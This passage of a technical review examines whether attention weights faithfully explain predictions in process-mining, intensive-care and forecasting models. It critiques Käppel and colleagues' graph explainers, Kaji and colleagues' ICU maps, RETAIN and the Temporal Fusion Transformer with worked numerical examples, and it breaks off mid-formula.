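This is weaker support than it looks. If the frozen model happens to have similar attention and predictions, it passes the check, but so little has changed that the check has tested very little. Wiegreffe and Pinter also froze only the attention weights, whereas Käppel and colleagues froze all the matrices in the attention layer, including those that produce the value vectors and combine the heads. A change in the predictions could therefore come entirely from damage to the values.

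The second check removes one event at a time in two ways and compares the resulting predictions. One method replaces the event with a padding symbol in the input, and the other keeps the input unchanged but sets the event's row and column to zero in every attention matrix. In the paper's illustration, removing the middle event of A, B, C gives the four activities probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 with padding and 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 with zeroed attention, a distance of 0.1. Across the test prefixes, most distances were close to zero, with small exceptions in the Helpdesk log. Käppel and colleagues conclude that individual attention values are relevant to the prediction.

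But the two methods would also agree if removing the event had no effect. Suppose a model uses only the last activity. In a prefix of ten events, removing any of the first nine by either method leaves the prediction unchanged, so nine of the ten distances are zero. This holds even if one of those nine events has a weight of 0.5. The check shows that an event's influence disappears when its attention does, but it cannot show that events with large weights have more influence than events with small ones. Testing that would require comparing each masked prediction with the original and relating the change to the event's weight.

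### The Backward Explainer: a union of small graphs

The first of the two methods, the Backward Explainer, makes a small graph for each prefix and merges it into the global graph at once. For each prefix it works as follows:

1. It makes random modifications of the prefix and keeps those for which the model's prediction stays close to the original.
2. For each modification it keeps, it adds up the heads' attention matrices and then sums each column, which gives the total attention that each event receives.
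3. It adds these totals by activity, rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, and calls an activity relevant if its total exceeds a threshold.
4. It lists the likely next activities, meaning all those whose predicted probability exceeds a second threshold. There may be several, for example where two steps can happen in either order.
5. It draws an arrow from every relevant activity to every likely next activity.

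After adding these arrows to the global graph, the method removes shortcuts. If the prefix ends in activity $z$ and the graph contains arrows from $u$ to $z$ and from $z$ to $v$, the method deletes any direct arrow from $u$ to $v$ to keep the graph close to the order in which activities follow each other. However, the model may have used $u$ to predict $v$. In that case, the deletion makes the graph less faithful to the model, even though it represents the process better.

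Summing attention weights by activity also favours activities that repeat. If seven follow-up calls each get a weight of 0.1 and a single offer gets 0.3, the calls total 0.7 and rank first, although the offer has the largest weight of any event. This matters for a log such as BPIC12_W, which has seven activities but averages 17.6 events per case.

A single prefix is enough to add an arrow to the global graph. Only the shortcut rule can then remove it, no matter how many later prefixes do not support it.

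### The Attention Exploration Explainer: scores before arrows

Käppel and colleagues designed their second method, the Attention Exploration Explainer, to fix this. It keeps a table with a row for each activity the model might predict and a column for each activity in the prefixes. It adds scores to the table one prefix at a time and draws arrows only at the end.

The method finds the positions of the relevant activities in a prefix as before. For every subset of these positions, it makes two altered versions of the prefix, one that hides the positions in the subset ("masking out a few") and one that hides every position outside it ("masking out most"). With ten relevant positions, this gives 2,048 versions of a single prefix.

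Write $p(a)$ for the original probability of a likely next activity $a$, and $\psi(b)$ for the total attention on activity $b$ in the original prefix. The symbols $p'(a)$ and $\psi'(b)$ stand for the same quantities after masking. The score that $b$ receives for predicting $a$ is then

$$s=\begin{cases}
-\,p(a)\,\psi(b) & b \text{ masked, prediction about the same}\\
+\,p(a)\,\psi(b) & b \text{ masked, prediction changed}\\
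+\,p(a)\,\psi'(b) & b \text{ kept, prediction about the same}\\
|\psi(b)-\psi'(b)|\;|p(a)-p'(a)| & b \text{ kept, prediction changed.}
\end{cases}$$

The first line is the most important. Attention weights are never negative, so averaging them can only dilute the evidence for an activity. Here, an activity loses points whenever the model can still make its prediction without it, and loses more if it had received a lot of attention. The scores therefore combine attention with the results of an intervention.

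The method adds up the scores over all prefixes, separately for the two kinds of masking. It then rescales each row to sum to 1 and draws an arrow if the score passes a threshold under either kind of masking.

### Ten prefixes through both methods

An invented refund process shows the difference. In nine cases, a clerk calls the customer and then checks the goods. The model predicts "Refund" with probability 0.9, and Check gets an attention of 0.9 and Call 0.1. In a tenth case, the clerk checks the goods first and then calls. The model predicts "Refund" with the same probability, but Call gets 0.9 and Check 0.1. In this example, both methods receive only these ten prefixes, the relevance threshold is 0.5, and the random modifications do not change the attention.

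The Backward Explainer finds Check relevant in the first nine prefixes and draws an arrow from Check to Refund. In the tenth, it finds Call relevant and draws an arrow from Call to Refund. The union contains both arrows but not the number of prefixes behind each, so it would look the same if Check had been relevant in 9,999 prefixes instead of nine.

For the Attention Exploration Explainer, suppose that masking the most attended activity reduces the probability of a refund to 0.1, while masking the other activity doesn't change it. To keep the calculation short, we also assume that masking one activity doesn't change the attention on the other, and we leave out the empty subset. Each prefix then gives two sets of scores.

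| Prefix | Masking | Hidden activity | Score for Check | Score for Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call, Check (9 cases) | a few | Check | 0.81 | 0 |
| Call, Check (9 cases) | most | Call | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| Check, Call (1 case) | a few | Call | 0 | 0.81 |
| Check, Call (1 case) | most | Check | −0.09 | 0.81 |

Under "masking out a few", Check totals 7.29 and Call totals 0.81, which are shares of 0.90 and 0.10. Under "masking out most", Check totals 7.20 and Call totals exactly 0, because Call's nine small losses cancel its one gain. With a threshold of 0.2, only the arrow from Check to Refund remains.

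Both graphs are correct, but the first is a union that contains whatever mattered at least once, while the second uses accumulated scores to select what usually matters. Masking showed that Call determined the tenth prediction, so the arrow that the second graph omits was true of that case. Only the first graph includes the reason the tenth customer is about to get a refund, and even there a reader would have to guess which of the two arrows applied.

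The accumulated scores also depend on how attention shifts when an activity is hidden. Attention weights in a row sum to 1, so hiding one activity may raise the attention on the other. If that attention rose from 0.1 to 0.3 in each case, the last line of the formula would add 0.16 to Call's score in each of the nine ordinary cases. Call's share under "masking out a few" would rise to 0.23, and the arrow from Call to Refund would return, even though Call alone could not sustain the prediction in those nine cases.

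### How the graphs scored

To evaluate the graphs, Käppel and colleagues turned each one into rules with a single activity on the left and all the activities its arrows lead to on the right. They then applied five measures:

- Correctness masks one activity at a time and correlates its importance to the model with its importance in the explanation. It ranges from −1 to 1.
- Completeness treats the right-hand sides of the rules as predictions and measures how well they match the model's own, as an F1 score.
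- Continuity measures whether slightly changed inputs get similar explanations.
- Contrastivity measures whether dissimilar inputs get different explanations. For both this and continuity, 1 is the best score.
- Compactness is the average number of activities on the right-hand side of a rule.

| Measure | Backward: mean (range over logs) | Exploration: mean (range over logs) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.70 (0.48 to 0.91) | 0.60 (0.48 to 0.73) |
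| Completeness | 0.22 (0.04 to 0.50) | 0.36 (0.07 to 0.79) |
| Continuity | 0.67 (0.19 to 0.95) | 0.93 (0.85 to 0.99) |
| Contrastivity | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.45) | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.26) |
| Compactness | 1.23 (0.19 to 2.56) | 2.44 (1.86 to 4.12) |

Correctness is the closest of the five to a test of faithfulness, and both methods do reasonably well on it. The Backward Explainer's mean covers only seven logs, because the researchers could not compute a value for BPIC13-I. The Exploration method averages 0.61 on the same seven logs, so the gap is still about 0.09. The paper gives the mean difference as 0.01 and describes the two methods as nearly identical in correctness, but its own results for the individual logs do not support this. The Exploration method is clearly worse on Sepsis (0.59 against 0.86) and Helpdesk (0.73 against 0.91). Käppel and colleagues attribute this to the extra arrows it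 finds, some of which are wrong. In Sepsis many explanations apply to only a few cases, and in Helpdesk the process changes over time.

Completeness is low for both methods. On the full loan log it is 0.06 and 0.07, so the graphs recover very little of what the model predicts. According to the paper, the arrows are mostly right but many are missing. The Exploration method's advantage comes largely from the two BPIC13 logs, where it scores 0.79 and 0.77. These logs have only four activities, and the method's rules name about two of them on average, so a rule will often contain the right activity by chance. On the other six logs the means are 0.16 and 0.21.

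The form of the rules may also reduce completeness. Because each rule has only one activity on the left, the rules cannot represent that the model predicts D after B and C together but not after either alone. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* makes a similar argument about attributions to single events, since an activity's effect often depends on its context.

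Käppel and colleagues prefer the Exploration method overall, mainly for its completeness and continuity. But continuity is hard to interpret on its own, because a method that returned the same graph for every input would score a perfect 1 for continuity and 0 for contrastivity. The Exploration method scores 0.93 and 0.12, which is close to that.

### What low contrastivity means for an unusual case

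Suppose a loan application follows an unusual path and a bank employee wants to know why the model predicts a cancellation. With a contrastivity of 0.12, the explanation will probably be much the same as for an ordinary application. It may still be correct, but the employee cannot tell from it whether the unusual path affected the prediction.

The researchers attribute the low scores to the model, which receives only activity names as input. They say it learns the most frequent paths through the process and gives a "standard" prediction even for a very unusual prefix. If so, the explanations are similar because the predictions are similar. The transformer's mean weighted F1 score is 0.74, and Käppel and colleagues say that many cases are impossible to decide from activity names, so the model predicts whatever is most common.

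More recent results make this plausible. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) compared large language models, smaller transformers and LSTMs with a baseline that looks only at the last activity and predicts whatever most often followed it in the training data. The large language models did not beat this baseline on five of seven logs. In one log of payment requests, ten distinct prefixes make up 78 percent of all prefixes, so there are few unusual cases to learn from. If a model behaves like this baseline, two very different cases that end in the same activity should get the same explanation, a single arrow from that activity.

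The 2012 loan log fits this pattern less well. It is the only log that both papers use, and one of the two on which the language models clearly beat the baseline. The language models also received resources, loan amounts and elapsed times, which the transformer of Käppel and colleagues did not. Contrastivity was also highest on this log, at 0.45 for the Backward Explainer and 0.26 for the Exploration method.

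The number of activities may explain part of the pattern. Five of the eight logs have seven activities or fewer, which leaves little room for explanations to differ. Contrastivity averages 0.08 and 0.07 for the two methods on these five logs, compared with 0.23 and 0.20 on the other three. One could separate the possible causes by measuring only pairs of prefixes for which the model makes different predictions. If the explanations were still alike, the cause would be the explanation method rather than the model.

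### Distant events and a single decisive value

*Universal Multi-Modal Traceformer* (Spaeh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer transformer that predicts the next activity and the time until it happens. It uses activity names and whatever other fields a log contains, such as amounts, resources and text. For each event, one kind of attention distributes weight over the fields, and a second kind then distributes weight over the events so far.

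Spaeh and colleagues pooled the attention over events across all predictions. On the three logs with long cases, between 47 and 59 percent of it went to events at least four positions back. They conclude that the model uses more than the latest events. But a model that spread its attention equally over the events at every step would produce similar figures. It would place about 48 percent of its attention at least four positions back in a case with 20 events, about the average for the 2012 loan log, and about 70 percent in a case with 44 events, the average in one of the other two logs. The model evidently gives weight to distant events, but the percentages do not show that it attends to them selectively. The researchers also did not test by intervention whether those events affect the predictions.

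The researchers did test the attention over fields. Their main example is a loan offer from another log, BPI-2017-Off, after four events. The model placed 95 percent of this attention on the credit score and predicted "Accepted" with probability 1.00. When the researchers replaced only the credit score with one from another case, that probability fell to zero and the prediction changed to "Refused". This example does not contradict the figures for distant events, because it involves a different kind of attention and a different log, in which no case has more than five events.

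The example is also more extreme than most. The researchers repeated the test on 48 confident predictions per log, replacing one field at a time. In BPI-2017-Off, replacing the most attended field lowered the probability by 0.34 on average, compared with 1.00 in the example. Still, replacing that field lowered the probability the most in 83 percent of these predictions, compared with 8 percent expected by chance. In the 2012 loan log, the same was true of 94 percent of predictions, compared with 20 percent by chance, and the average drop was 0.79. Replacing a field with middling attention had no measurable effect in either log. The match between attention and effect was weaker in two logs of building permits, where the extra fields contribute little to the predictions. For confident predictions in the two loan logs, this kind of attention map usually identifies the field that matters most.

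In the same weights, the name of the current activity received less than an equal share of attention on average, although it is more informative about the next activity than any other field. Spaeh and colleagues explain that the model already receives the activity by another route and does not need to attend to it here. A ranking of fields by mean attention would therefore mislead a reader by placing the activity near the bottom, even though the model depends on it.

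Without the extra fields, the model's accuracy on BPI-2017-Off falls from 92 to about 74 percent. A graph of activities like those of Käppel and colleagues could describe that weaker model, but it cannot show a credit score. Two offers with the same four activities would have the same arrows, even if the full model predicted that one would be accepted and the other refused.

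## An intensive-care predictor: the average patient and the single patient

A patient in intensive care generates hundreds of measurements a day, while a loan offer has only a handful of fields, so the average attention map and a single patient's map can differ on many more inputs. *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events in the intensive care unit* (Kaji, Zech and colleagues, 2019) includes both kinds of map for the same models. The models are dated, but their attention layer is simple enough that we can trace where the two maps differ.

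### One map for a whole stay

The data come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Kaji and colleagues used 56,841 stays of at least two days, cut the longer ones off at 14 days and padded the shorter ones with zeros to the same length. Each day has up to 225 variables, such as the highest value of a blood test or a 1 for a drug the patient received. For each day, three separate LSTMs predict whether the patient has sepsis, has a heart attack or receives the antibiotic vancomycin.

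Before the LSTM reads the data, an attention layer rescales them:

$$a_k = \mathrm{softmax}(W_k x_k), \qquad y_k = a_k \odot x_k .$$

Here $x_k$ contains the 14 daily values of variable $k$, $W_k$ is a learned matrix, $a_k$ contains the 14 attention weights, and $y_k$ is what the LSTM receives. The softmax runs over days, separately for each variable, so the 14 weights for heart rate sum to 1, and so do the 14 weights for nitroglycerin.

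When the models predicted each day from earlier days only, their AUCs were 0.876 for sepsis, 0.823 for heart attack and 0.833 for vancomycin. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive day above a random negative one. With data from the day itself included, the AUCs rose to 0.952, 0.834 and 0.904. The heart-attack model is weaker than its AUC suggests, since only 2 percent of its next-day alarms were correct, partly because the researchers had to train it on heart-attack patients alone.

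The model uses one set of weights for all the daily predictions in a stay, so each map describes the whole stay rather than a single prediction. The score for each day also depends on the values from all 14 days. If the model receives a complete stay, a measurement on day 9 can change the weight on day 2, and the map then reflects information that no doctor had on day 2.

### Days since admission and days before the event

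Kaji and colleagues averaged the maps over test patients. For all three outcomes, the averaged maps give more weight to the first days. In the vancomycin model, the first day received the most attention. The researchers attribute this to the length of a typical course, since a patient who starts the drug on day 1 will probably still be on it several days later. In the heart-attack model, the top variable on the most attended day was maximum hematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells).

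The three single-patient maps highlighted different inputs. For the heart-attack patient, the map highlighted nitroglycerin, which widens blood vessels, on the day of the attack. For the patient with sepsis, it highlighted the antibiotic ceftriaxone and the stomach drug ranitidine in the days before. For the third patient, it highlighted the antibiotic cefepime and two blood-pressure drugs, phenylephrine and labetalol, in the days before vancomycin.

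Both views can be correct. For example, ten patients might each stay ten days and receive nitroglycerin once, each on a different day. In each patient's map, nitroglycerin gets a weight of 0.55 on the day the patient receives it and 0.05 on each of the other nine days. Its average across patients is 0.10 on every day. If maximum hematocrit gets 0.20 on day 1 in all ten patients, it ranks first on day 1 of the averaged map, even though nitroglycerin has the highest single weight in every patient's own map.

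The line is flat because we count days from admission. If we counted from the day the drug was given, nitroglycerin would average 0.55 on day zero. Kaji and colleagues averaged by day of stay but read the single-patient maps at 48 hours before the event, 24 hours before it and on the day itself, so part of the contrast between their two views comes from measuring time differently. Averages aligned on the event would show how much.

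For many patients the two clocks nearly coincide, because about two thirds of the positive heart-attack days fell within the first three days of a stay and the other two outcomes also clustered early. The early emphasis in the averages may therefore reflect when these events usually happen.

### Which days matter and which variables matter

Each variable's weights sum to 1 over the 14 days, so its mean weight is always 1/14. Heart rate, age and a stomach drug therefore all get the same total attention over a whole stay. The weights can show on which days a variable counted most, but not whether it counted more than another variable.

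Kaji and colleagues nevertheless list the "most influential" variables for each patient by choosing those with the highest weights on a given day. This finds the variables whose weight is most concentrated on that day, which are not necessarily the ones that most influence the prediction. For example, the study defines sepsis as a diagnosis code for infection plus at least two of four signs: a fast heart rate, fast breathing, an abnormal temperature or an abnormal white-cell count. All four were inputs, so the same-day model had half of the definition in its input data. Yet the discussion of the sepsis maps singles out ceftriaxone, ranitidine, several other drugs, hematocrit and diastolic blood pressure, but none of the four signs. If heart rate matters every day, its weight is spread over every day, so it is unlikely to rank first on any of them. A drug that the patient receives once is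 much more likely to rank first.

Age may have the same problem. It received less attention than other variables in the heart-attack model. Kaji and colleagues suggest that age stops being informative when every patient in the training set has had a heart attack. That is reasonable, but age also stays the same throughout a stay, so it doesn't stand out on any day.

In *Interpretability of time-series deep learning models*, Gandin, Scagnetto and colleagues (2021) changed the direction of the softmax so that the weights sum to 1 over the variables within each time step. An invented example shows how much this changes the weights. The first two columns give the exponentials of the scores for two variables on two days, and the last two give the weights on day 2 under each kind of normalisation.

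| Variable | Day 1 | Day 2 | Weight on day 2, over days | Weight on day 2, over variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 40 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Nitroglycerin | 1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

On day 2, normalising over days puts nitroglycerin first, while normalising over variables puts heart rate first. (Two real models would also learn different scores.) Normalising over variables also gives every day a total weight of 1, so the map can no longer be used to rank days.

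Gandin and colleagues used the first ten hours of data from 10,616 heart patients in MIMIC-III to predict death within a week. They ranked the 48 variables for the whole cohort by averaging each patient's attention weights over the ten hours and taking the median across patients. Two drugs that raise blood pressure, norepinephrine and phenylephrine, ranked highest, and oxygen saturation ranked eighth. The weights correlated at 0.61 with the sizes of the coefficients in a logistic regression that predicted almost as well.

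They also published maps for two patients with heart failure, one who survived and one who died. Oxygen saturation ranked first for both, well above its rank in the cohort. It was low only in the first hour in the survivor, but did not recover in the patient who died. This difference is visible only in the measurements. Gandin and colleagues acknowledge that their weights cannot distinguish variables that raise the risk from those that lower it, and Kaji and colleagues say the same of theirs.

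A model with two sets of weights can rank both variables and times. In *Development of Attention-based Prediction Models for All-cause Mortality*, Carrasco-Ribelles, Cabrera-Bean and colleagues (2025) built one from the yearly health records of about 1.4 million people aged 65 or over in Catalonia. One set covers the variables within each year, and the other covers the years.

The average map over 136,482 test patients differs from the maps for two individuals in both the timing and the variables it emphasizes. For death within a year, the average put the most weight on people's condition at the start of their records. Its top variables were mostly signs of frailty, such as falls, and of serious illness, such as heart disease. In the two individual maps, the weight was spread more evenly over the years, and the number of drugs and years of smoking stood out. For admission to a nursing home,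 visits to primary care had the most weight in the average. They also mattered greatly for the 86-year-old woman who was not admitted, but for the 95-year-old man who was, hospital admissions and other signs of frailty contributed.

In these individual maps, Carrasco-Ribelles and colleagues show only the top five variables for each year and rescale the displayed weights to run from 0 to 1. A bright cell therefore has a high weight only relative to the other cells shown, and a reader cannot compare its value with the average or with the other patient's map.

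### What happens to the empty days

Kaji and colleagues cite an average stay of 3.8 days in American intensive-care units. They dropped the shortest stays from their data, but many of the 14-day records probably still consist largely of padding, the zeros that stand for days after discharge.

The model masks this padding only after the attention layer, when the softmax has already divided the weight among all 14 days. An empty day contributes zero whatever its weight, so the weight it receives only reduces what is left for the real days.

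Whether padding shifts the average towards early days depends on the details. Consider a stay of 4 days and a stay of 14 days, for a variable on which the model favours no day over another:

- If the softmax covers all 14 days in both stays, every day gets 0.071 and the average is flat.
- If the researchers then set the weights on empty days to zero before averaging, day 1 averages 0.071 and day 10 averages 0.036.
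- If the softmax covers only real days, each day of the short stay gets 0.25, and the averages are 0.16 for day 1 and 0.036 for day 10.

In the last two cases, the average favours early days although neither patient's map does. Kaji and colleagues excluded empty days when they measured accuracy, but they describe the maps as averages of the raw softmax outputs, which matches the first case. If so, arithmetic alone did not produce the early emphasis, but training could have. Weight on day 12 is wasted for a patient who left on day 4, so if a model benefits from passing larger values to the LSTM, training may shift weight to early days whatever their medical importance.

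Averaging attention separately for stays of each length would test this. *Explainable deep learning for disease activity prediction in chronic inflammatory joint diseases* (Trottet, Allam and colleagues, 2024) did something similar for arthritis patients, grouping them by length of history. For the earliest predictions, about a third of the weight went to demographics, medication and patients' own reports, and the rest to clinical measurements. The share of clinical measurements grew as the history got longer. An overall average would have mixed these patterns in proportions that depended on how many visits the patients had.

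Trottet and colleagues also found that the model gave clinical measurements less weight, on average, for patients whose disease score improved by at least 20 percent at the next visit than for other patients. When the model makes its prediction, nobody knows yet whether the patient will improve that much, so a doctor cannot tell which group's average applies to a new patient.

### Treatments as clues

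Kaji and colleagues mainly warn that their models exploit what clinicians have already decided. They had removed troponin, the blood marker that defines a heart attack in their study, from the heart-attack model, but the model could still use nitroglycerin as a sign of the diagnosis. Cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics that includes ceftriaxone and cefepime, were a sign of infection. Other antibiotics and drugs that raise blood pressure suggested that vancomycin would follow. Doctors learn little from a prediction based on these drugs that they did not already know when they prescribed them.

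The single-patient maps show this most clearly because they place a drug next to the event. Phenylephrine on the day before vancomycin looks like a step in treating a worsening infection. The averaged maps also contain drugs, including antibiotics in the vancomycin model, but they cannot show that a drug came just before an event. They are still needed because three patients are too few to show how common the pattern is. Neither type of map shows how much the predictions depend on the drugs. One could test this by retraining the models without treatment variables and comparing the next-day AUCs, or by removing nitroglycerin from individual records and measuring how far the predicted risk falls.

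Clinicians' decisions can also enter a model through the timing of tests. *CVTA*, the forecasting model for irregular measurements, computes its attention weights from learned settings for each variable, the time since its last measurement and whether it has been measured at all, and only then applies the weights to the measured values. Two patients with the same tests at the same times therefore get identical attention maps, even if one has normal results and the other is dying. But timing is informative in hospital data, because doctors repeat a lactate test every 2 to 4 hours in unstable patients and every 6 to 12 hours in more stable ones. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (2026) similarly notes that missing values partly reflect how ill a patient is and how the unit works.

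Medical knowledge is a weak check on such maps because it can often explain whatever they highlight. Kaji and colleagues suggest that diastolic pressure matters in the sepsis model because a fall may signal septic shock and a rise may signal that the patient is receiving fluids, so a change in either direction would have an explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (2026), a review, warns that clinical papers often confuse attention weights with importance scores. It still considers attention useful for interpretation, but its main example is a model whose weights match the known effects of anaesthetics on brain waves, which is evidence that the weights are plausible rather than faithful.

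### RETAIN: from attention to signed contributions

An earlier model, *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016), had a way to recover the missing direction. It predicted heart failure from the diagnoses, drugs and procedures recorded at a patient's visits, with an AUC of 0.871, the same as that of an ordinary recurrent network.

RETAIN has nearly the same structure as the shared loan model, with a weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit and a vector $\beta_j$ of weights for the entries of the visit's embedding. Its recurrent networks only produce these weights. The path from the inputs to the final score is otherwise linear, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per input plus a constant:

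$$\omega(y, x_{j,k}) = \alpha_j\, W\left(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\right) x_{j,k} .$$

Here $x_{j,k}$ is the value of code $k$ at visit $j$ (1 if the record contains the code), $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the code's embedding, and $W$ contains the output weights. The explanation of the loan model left out the input value and the output weights. Including them gives each contribution a sign, and a positive contribution raises the predicted risk.

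In this invented patient with two visits, embeddings have a single entry and the output weight is 2:

| Visit | Code | $\alpha_j$ | $\beta_j$ | Embedding | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skin disorder | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 2 | Irregular heartbeat | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Drug for irregular heartbeat | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.625 | −0.30 |

The first visit gets more than twice as much attention as the second but contributes 0.07, while the second contributes 0.30. Attention alone also doesn't show that the second visit contains one code that raises the risk and one that lowers it.

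Kaji and colleagues considered RETAIN's extra calculation a drawback and designed their attention layer so that users could read the weights directly. But their LSTM comes after this layer, so their model has no exact formula like RETAIN's.

Choi and colleagues examined one real patient whose early visits were for skin problems and later visits for heart problems. The skin codes contributed little, and the predicted risk was 24.7 percent. When they reversed the order of the visits, the risk fell to 9.0 percent. When they instead added two drugs for irregular heartbeat to the original record, the risk fell to 21.7 percent, and the drugs had negative contributions, as the formula implies.

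Adding the drugs also reduced the positive contributions of two heart conditions at the last visit. The formula treats $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as fixed, so a code's contribution leaves out its influence on the weights of other codes, an indirect effect also present in the loan models. Removing a code can therefore change the score by more or less than its contribution. Averaging signed contributions can also hide a code's effect. If a code contributes 0.3 for half the patients and −0.3 for the other half, its mean contribution is zero, even though it affects everyone's prediction.

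Later variants have weakened the exact link between contributions and score. AlSaad, Malluhi and Boughorbel (2022) removed the visit weights $\alpha_j$ in *PredictPTB*, a model that predicts premature birth. They also passed the embeddings through a non-linear function that their contribution formula leaves out, so the contributions need not add up to the score. For one woman, PredictPTB highlighted visits for anxiety and a throat infection about a month before the birth, while RETAIN highlighted visits from more than a year earlier. They prefer PredictPTB's explanation because it fits known risk factors better, but the two models were trained separately and may rely on different visits.

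Li and Padman (2025), in *Chain-of-Influence*, keep $\alpha$, $\beta$, the embedding and the input value in their contribution formula but drop the output weights. The formula also omits the model's transformer layers between the embedding and the output. They report that deletion tests support the resulting scores for kidney disease and for deaths in intensive care. An input can pass such a test because removing it changes the prediction, but without the output weights, the sign of its score does not show whether it raised or lowered the patient's risk.

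## The Temporal Fusion Transformer: measuring how far one forecast departs from the average

The hospital studies compared average maps with single-patient maps by eye. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) replaced that comparison with a number. The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) forecasts several future values at once, such as the sales of one product in one shop on each of the next 30 days. Each step ahead is called a horizon, and for each horizon the model predicts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the value.

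Lim and colleagues wanted to explain the model's behaviour across a whole dataset, because earlier work on attention had mostly examined interesting single cases. They used the model's weights to measure three things: the spread of each variable's weight, the average attention at each distance into the past, and how far a single attention map is from the average map.

### Weights over variables and over time

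The TFT takes in fixed facts (the product and the shop), past measurements (sales so far) and what the forecaster already knows about the future (holidays and planned promotions). For each group, a small network gives every variable a weight, and a softmax makes the group's weights sum to 1. For past and future inputs, the network computes new weights at every time step. The model multiplies each variable's representation by its weight and adds up the results, so these variable selection weights work much like attention over variables.

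An LSTM then reads the time steps in order, and a single attention layer distributes weight over them. In an ordinary transformer each head has its own value matrix, so the same weight means something different in each head. Suppose one head gives yesterday a weight of 0.9 and extracts the level of sales from it, while another gives yesterday 0.1 and extracts whether there was a promotion. The mean of 0.5 describes neither. In the TFT all heads share one value matrix $W_V$, and the output of the attention layer is

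$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{h=1}^{m}A_h\right) V\,W_V\,W_H ,$$

where $A_h$ contains the attention weights of head $h$, $m$ is the number of heads, $V$ contains the representations of the time steps, and $W_H$ is a final linear mapping. The mean over heads is now exactly the set of weights that the layer uses, so there is no need to choose between mean and maximum, the choice that Lopardo and colleagues warned about.

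These weights are only indirectly related to the forecast. As in the recurrent networks of Jain and Wallace, the LSTM mixes information from neighbouring time steps before the attention layer. After that layer, a gate controls how much of its output the model adds to the earlier values, and another connection bypasses the layer. If the gate is nearly closed, the attention map can change completely while the forecast stays almost the same.

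### What a spread adds to an average

For each variable, Lim and colleagues give the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its weight over the test set. These are some of the weights on future inputs for two of their datasets, grocery sales in Ecuador's Favorita shops and the volatility (size of daily fluctuations) of 31 stock indices:

| Dataset | Future input | 10th | 50th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
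| Retail | National holiday | 0.145 | 0.220 | 0.242 |
| Retail | Promotion | 0.155 | 0.170 | 0.182 |
| Retail | Month | 0.111 | 0.155 | 0.240 |
| Retail | Day of month | 0.056 | 0.116 | 0.138 |
| Volatility | Day of month | 0.069 | 0.635 | 0.913 |
| Volatility | Month | 0.008 | 0.055 | 0.713 |

In the retail data, promotions have a slightly higher median weight than the month. But promotions get about the same weight in nearly every forecast, while the weight on the month more than doubles between the 10th and the 90th percentile. The median is therefore roughly right for promotions in almost any single forecast, but may be far off for the month.

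The weights are more extreme on the volatility data. By median weight, the month ranks fourth of five future inputs, yet in a tenth of cases it gets at least 0.713. The day of the month gets at least 0.913 in a tenth of cases. Since the weights sum to 1, these cannot be the same cases, so the model must have at least two very different patterns of weights. One average per variable would hide this. The percentiles show it, but not which forecasts have which pattern.

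These figures also describe only one trained model. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) trained the TFT five times on German electricity demand and five times on electricity prices. The standard deviation of a variable's importance between runs averaged 5.57 percentage points for demand and 5.39 for prices. In the full retail table, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is smaller than that for 23 of 28 variables. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that retraining a TFT can change a weight more than switching from one forecast to another.

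On artificial data with known importance values, the TFT's weights were off by 8.04 percentage points on average, and it gave some weight to two variables that were pure noise. Hertel and colleagues' own model was off by 1.64 points. They defined the correct values as Shapley values of the process that generated the data, which favours methods like theirs that compute Shapley values. That definition does less to explain why the TFT gave weight to pure noise.

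A removal test supports the same conclusion. In *Interpretable Short-Term Electric Load Forecasting*, Nicola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) trained a TFT on the hourly electricity use of a university building in Palermo, using a week of data to predict the next 24 hours. Past electricity use had the highest average weight among the past inputs, and solar irradiance had most of the weight given to weather. They then removed the variables one at a time, starting with the lowest weight, and retrained the model after each removal. Errors rose sharply only when they removed past electricity use. The weather variables had weight in the original model, but a retrained model could evidently do about as well without them.

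### Average attention by lag

The second reading averages the attention weights at each lag, the number of time steps before the forecast. The TFT always reads a window of the same length, so the padding and choice of starting point that complicated the hospital averages do not affect this one. For hourly electricity use and road traffic, the average has spikes 24 hours apart. For retail sales, it has a weaker weekly rhythm, and the last few days get the most weight. For volatility, it is flat. Arik and Pfister (2021), in *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, say the traffic spikes occur because the model gives most weight to the same time of day on earlier days.

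Peaks remain after averaging only if they line up, as with nitroglycerin in the hospital example. In the Palermo building, attention peaked at about 11:00 to 12:00 on each past day, whichever hour the model was forecasting. Nicola and colleagues could see these peaks because they averaged only forecasts that start at midnight. If they had included forecasts starting at every hour, noon would have fallen at every lag from 1 to 24 equally often, and the average would have lost its daily peaks.

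### The distance from the average map

The third reading starts from the average map for one entity, such as one stock index. Write $\alpha_n(t,\tau)$ for the weight on position $n$ when the model, at time $t$, forecasts horizon $\tau$. Over $T$ forecast times, the average map for that horizon is

$$\bar\alpha_n(\tau)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_n(t,\tau).$$

The distance between two sets of weights $p$ and $q$, each summing to 1, is

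$$\kappa(p,q)=\sqrt{1-\sum_{n}\sqrt{p_n q_n}} .$$

The sum inside is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, a measure of overlap. It is 1 for identical maps, which gives a distance of 0, and it is 0 for maps that share no position, which gives a distance of 1. The final score averages the distance over all $\tau_{\max}$ horizons:

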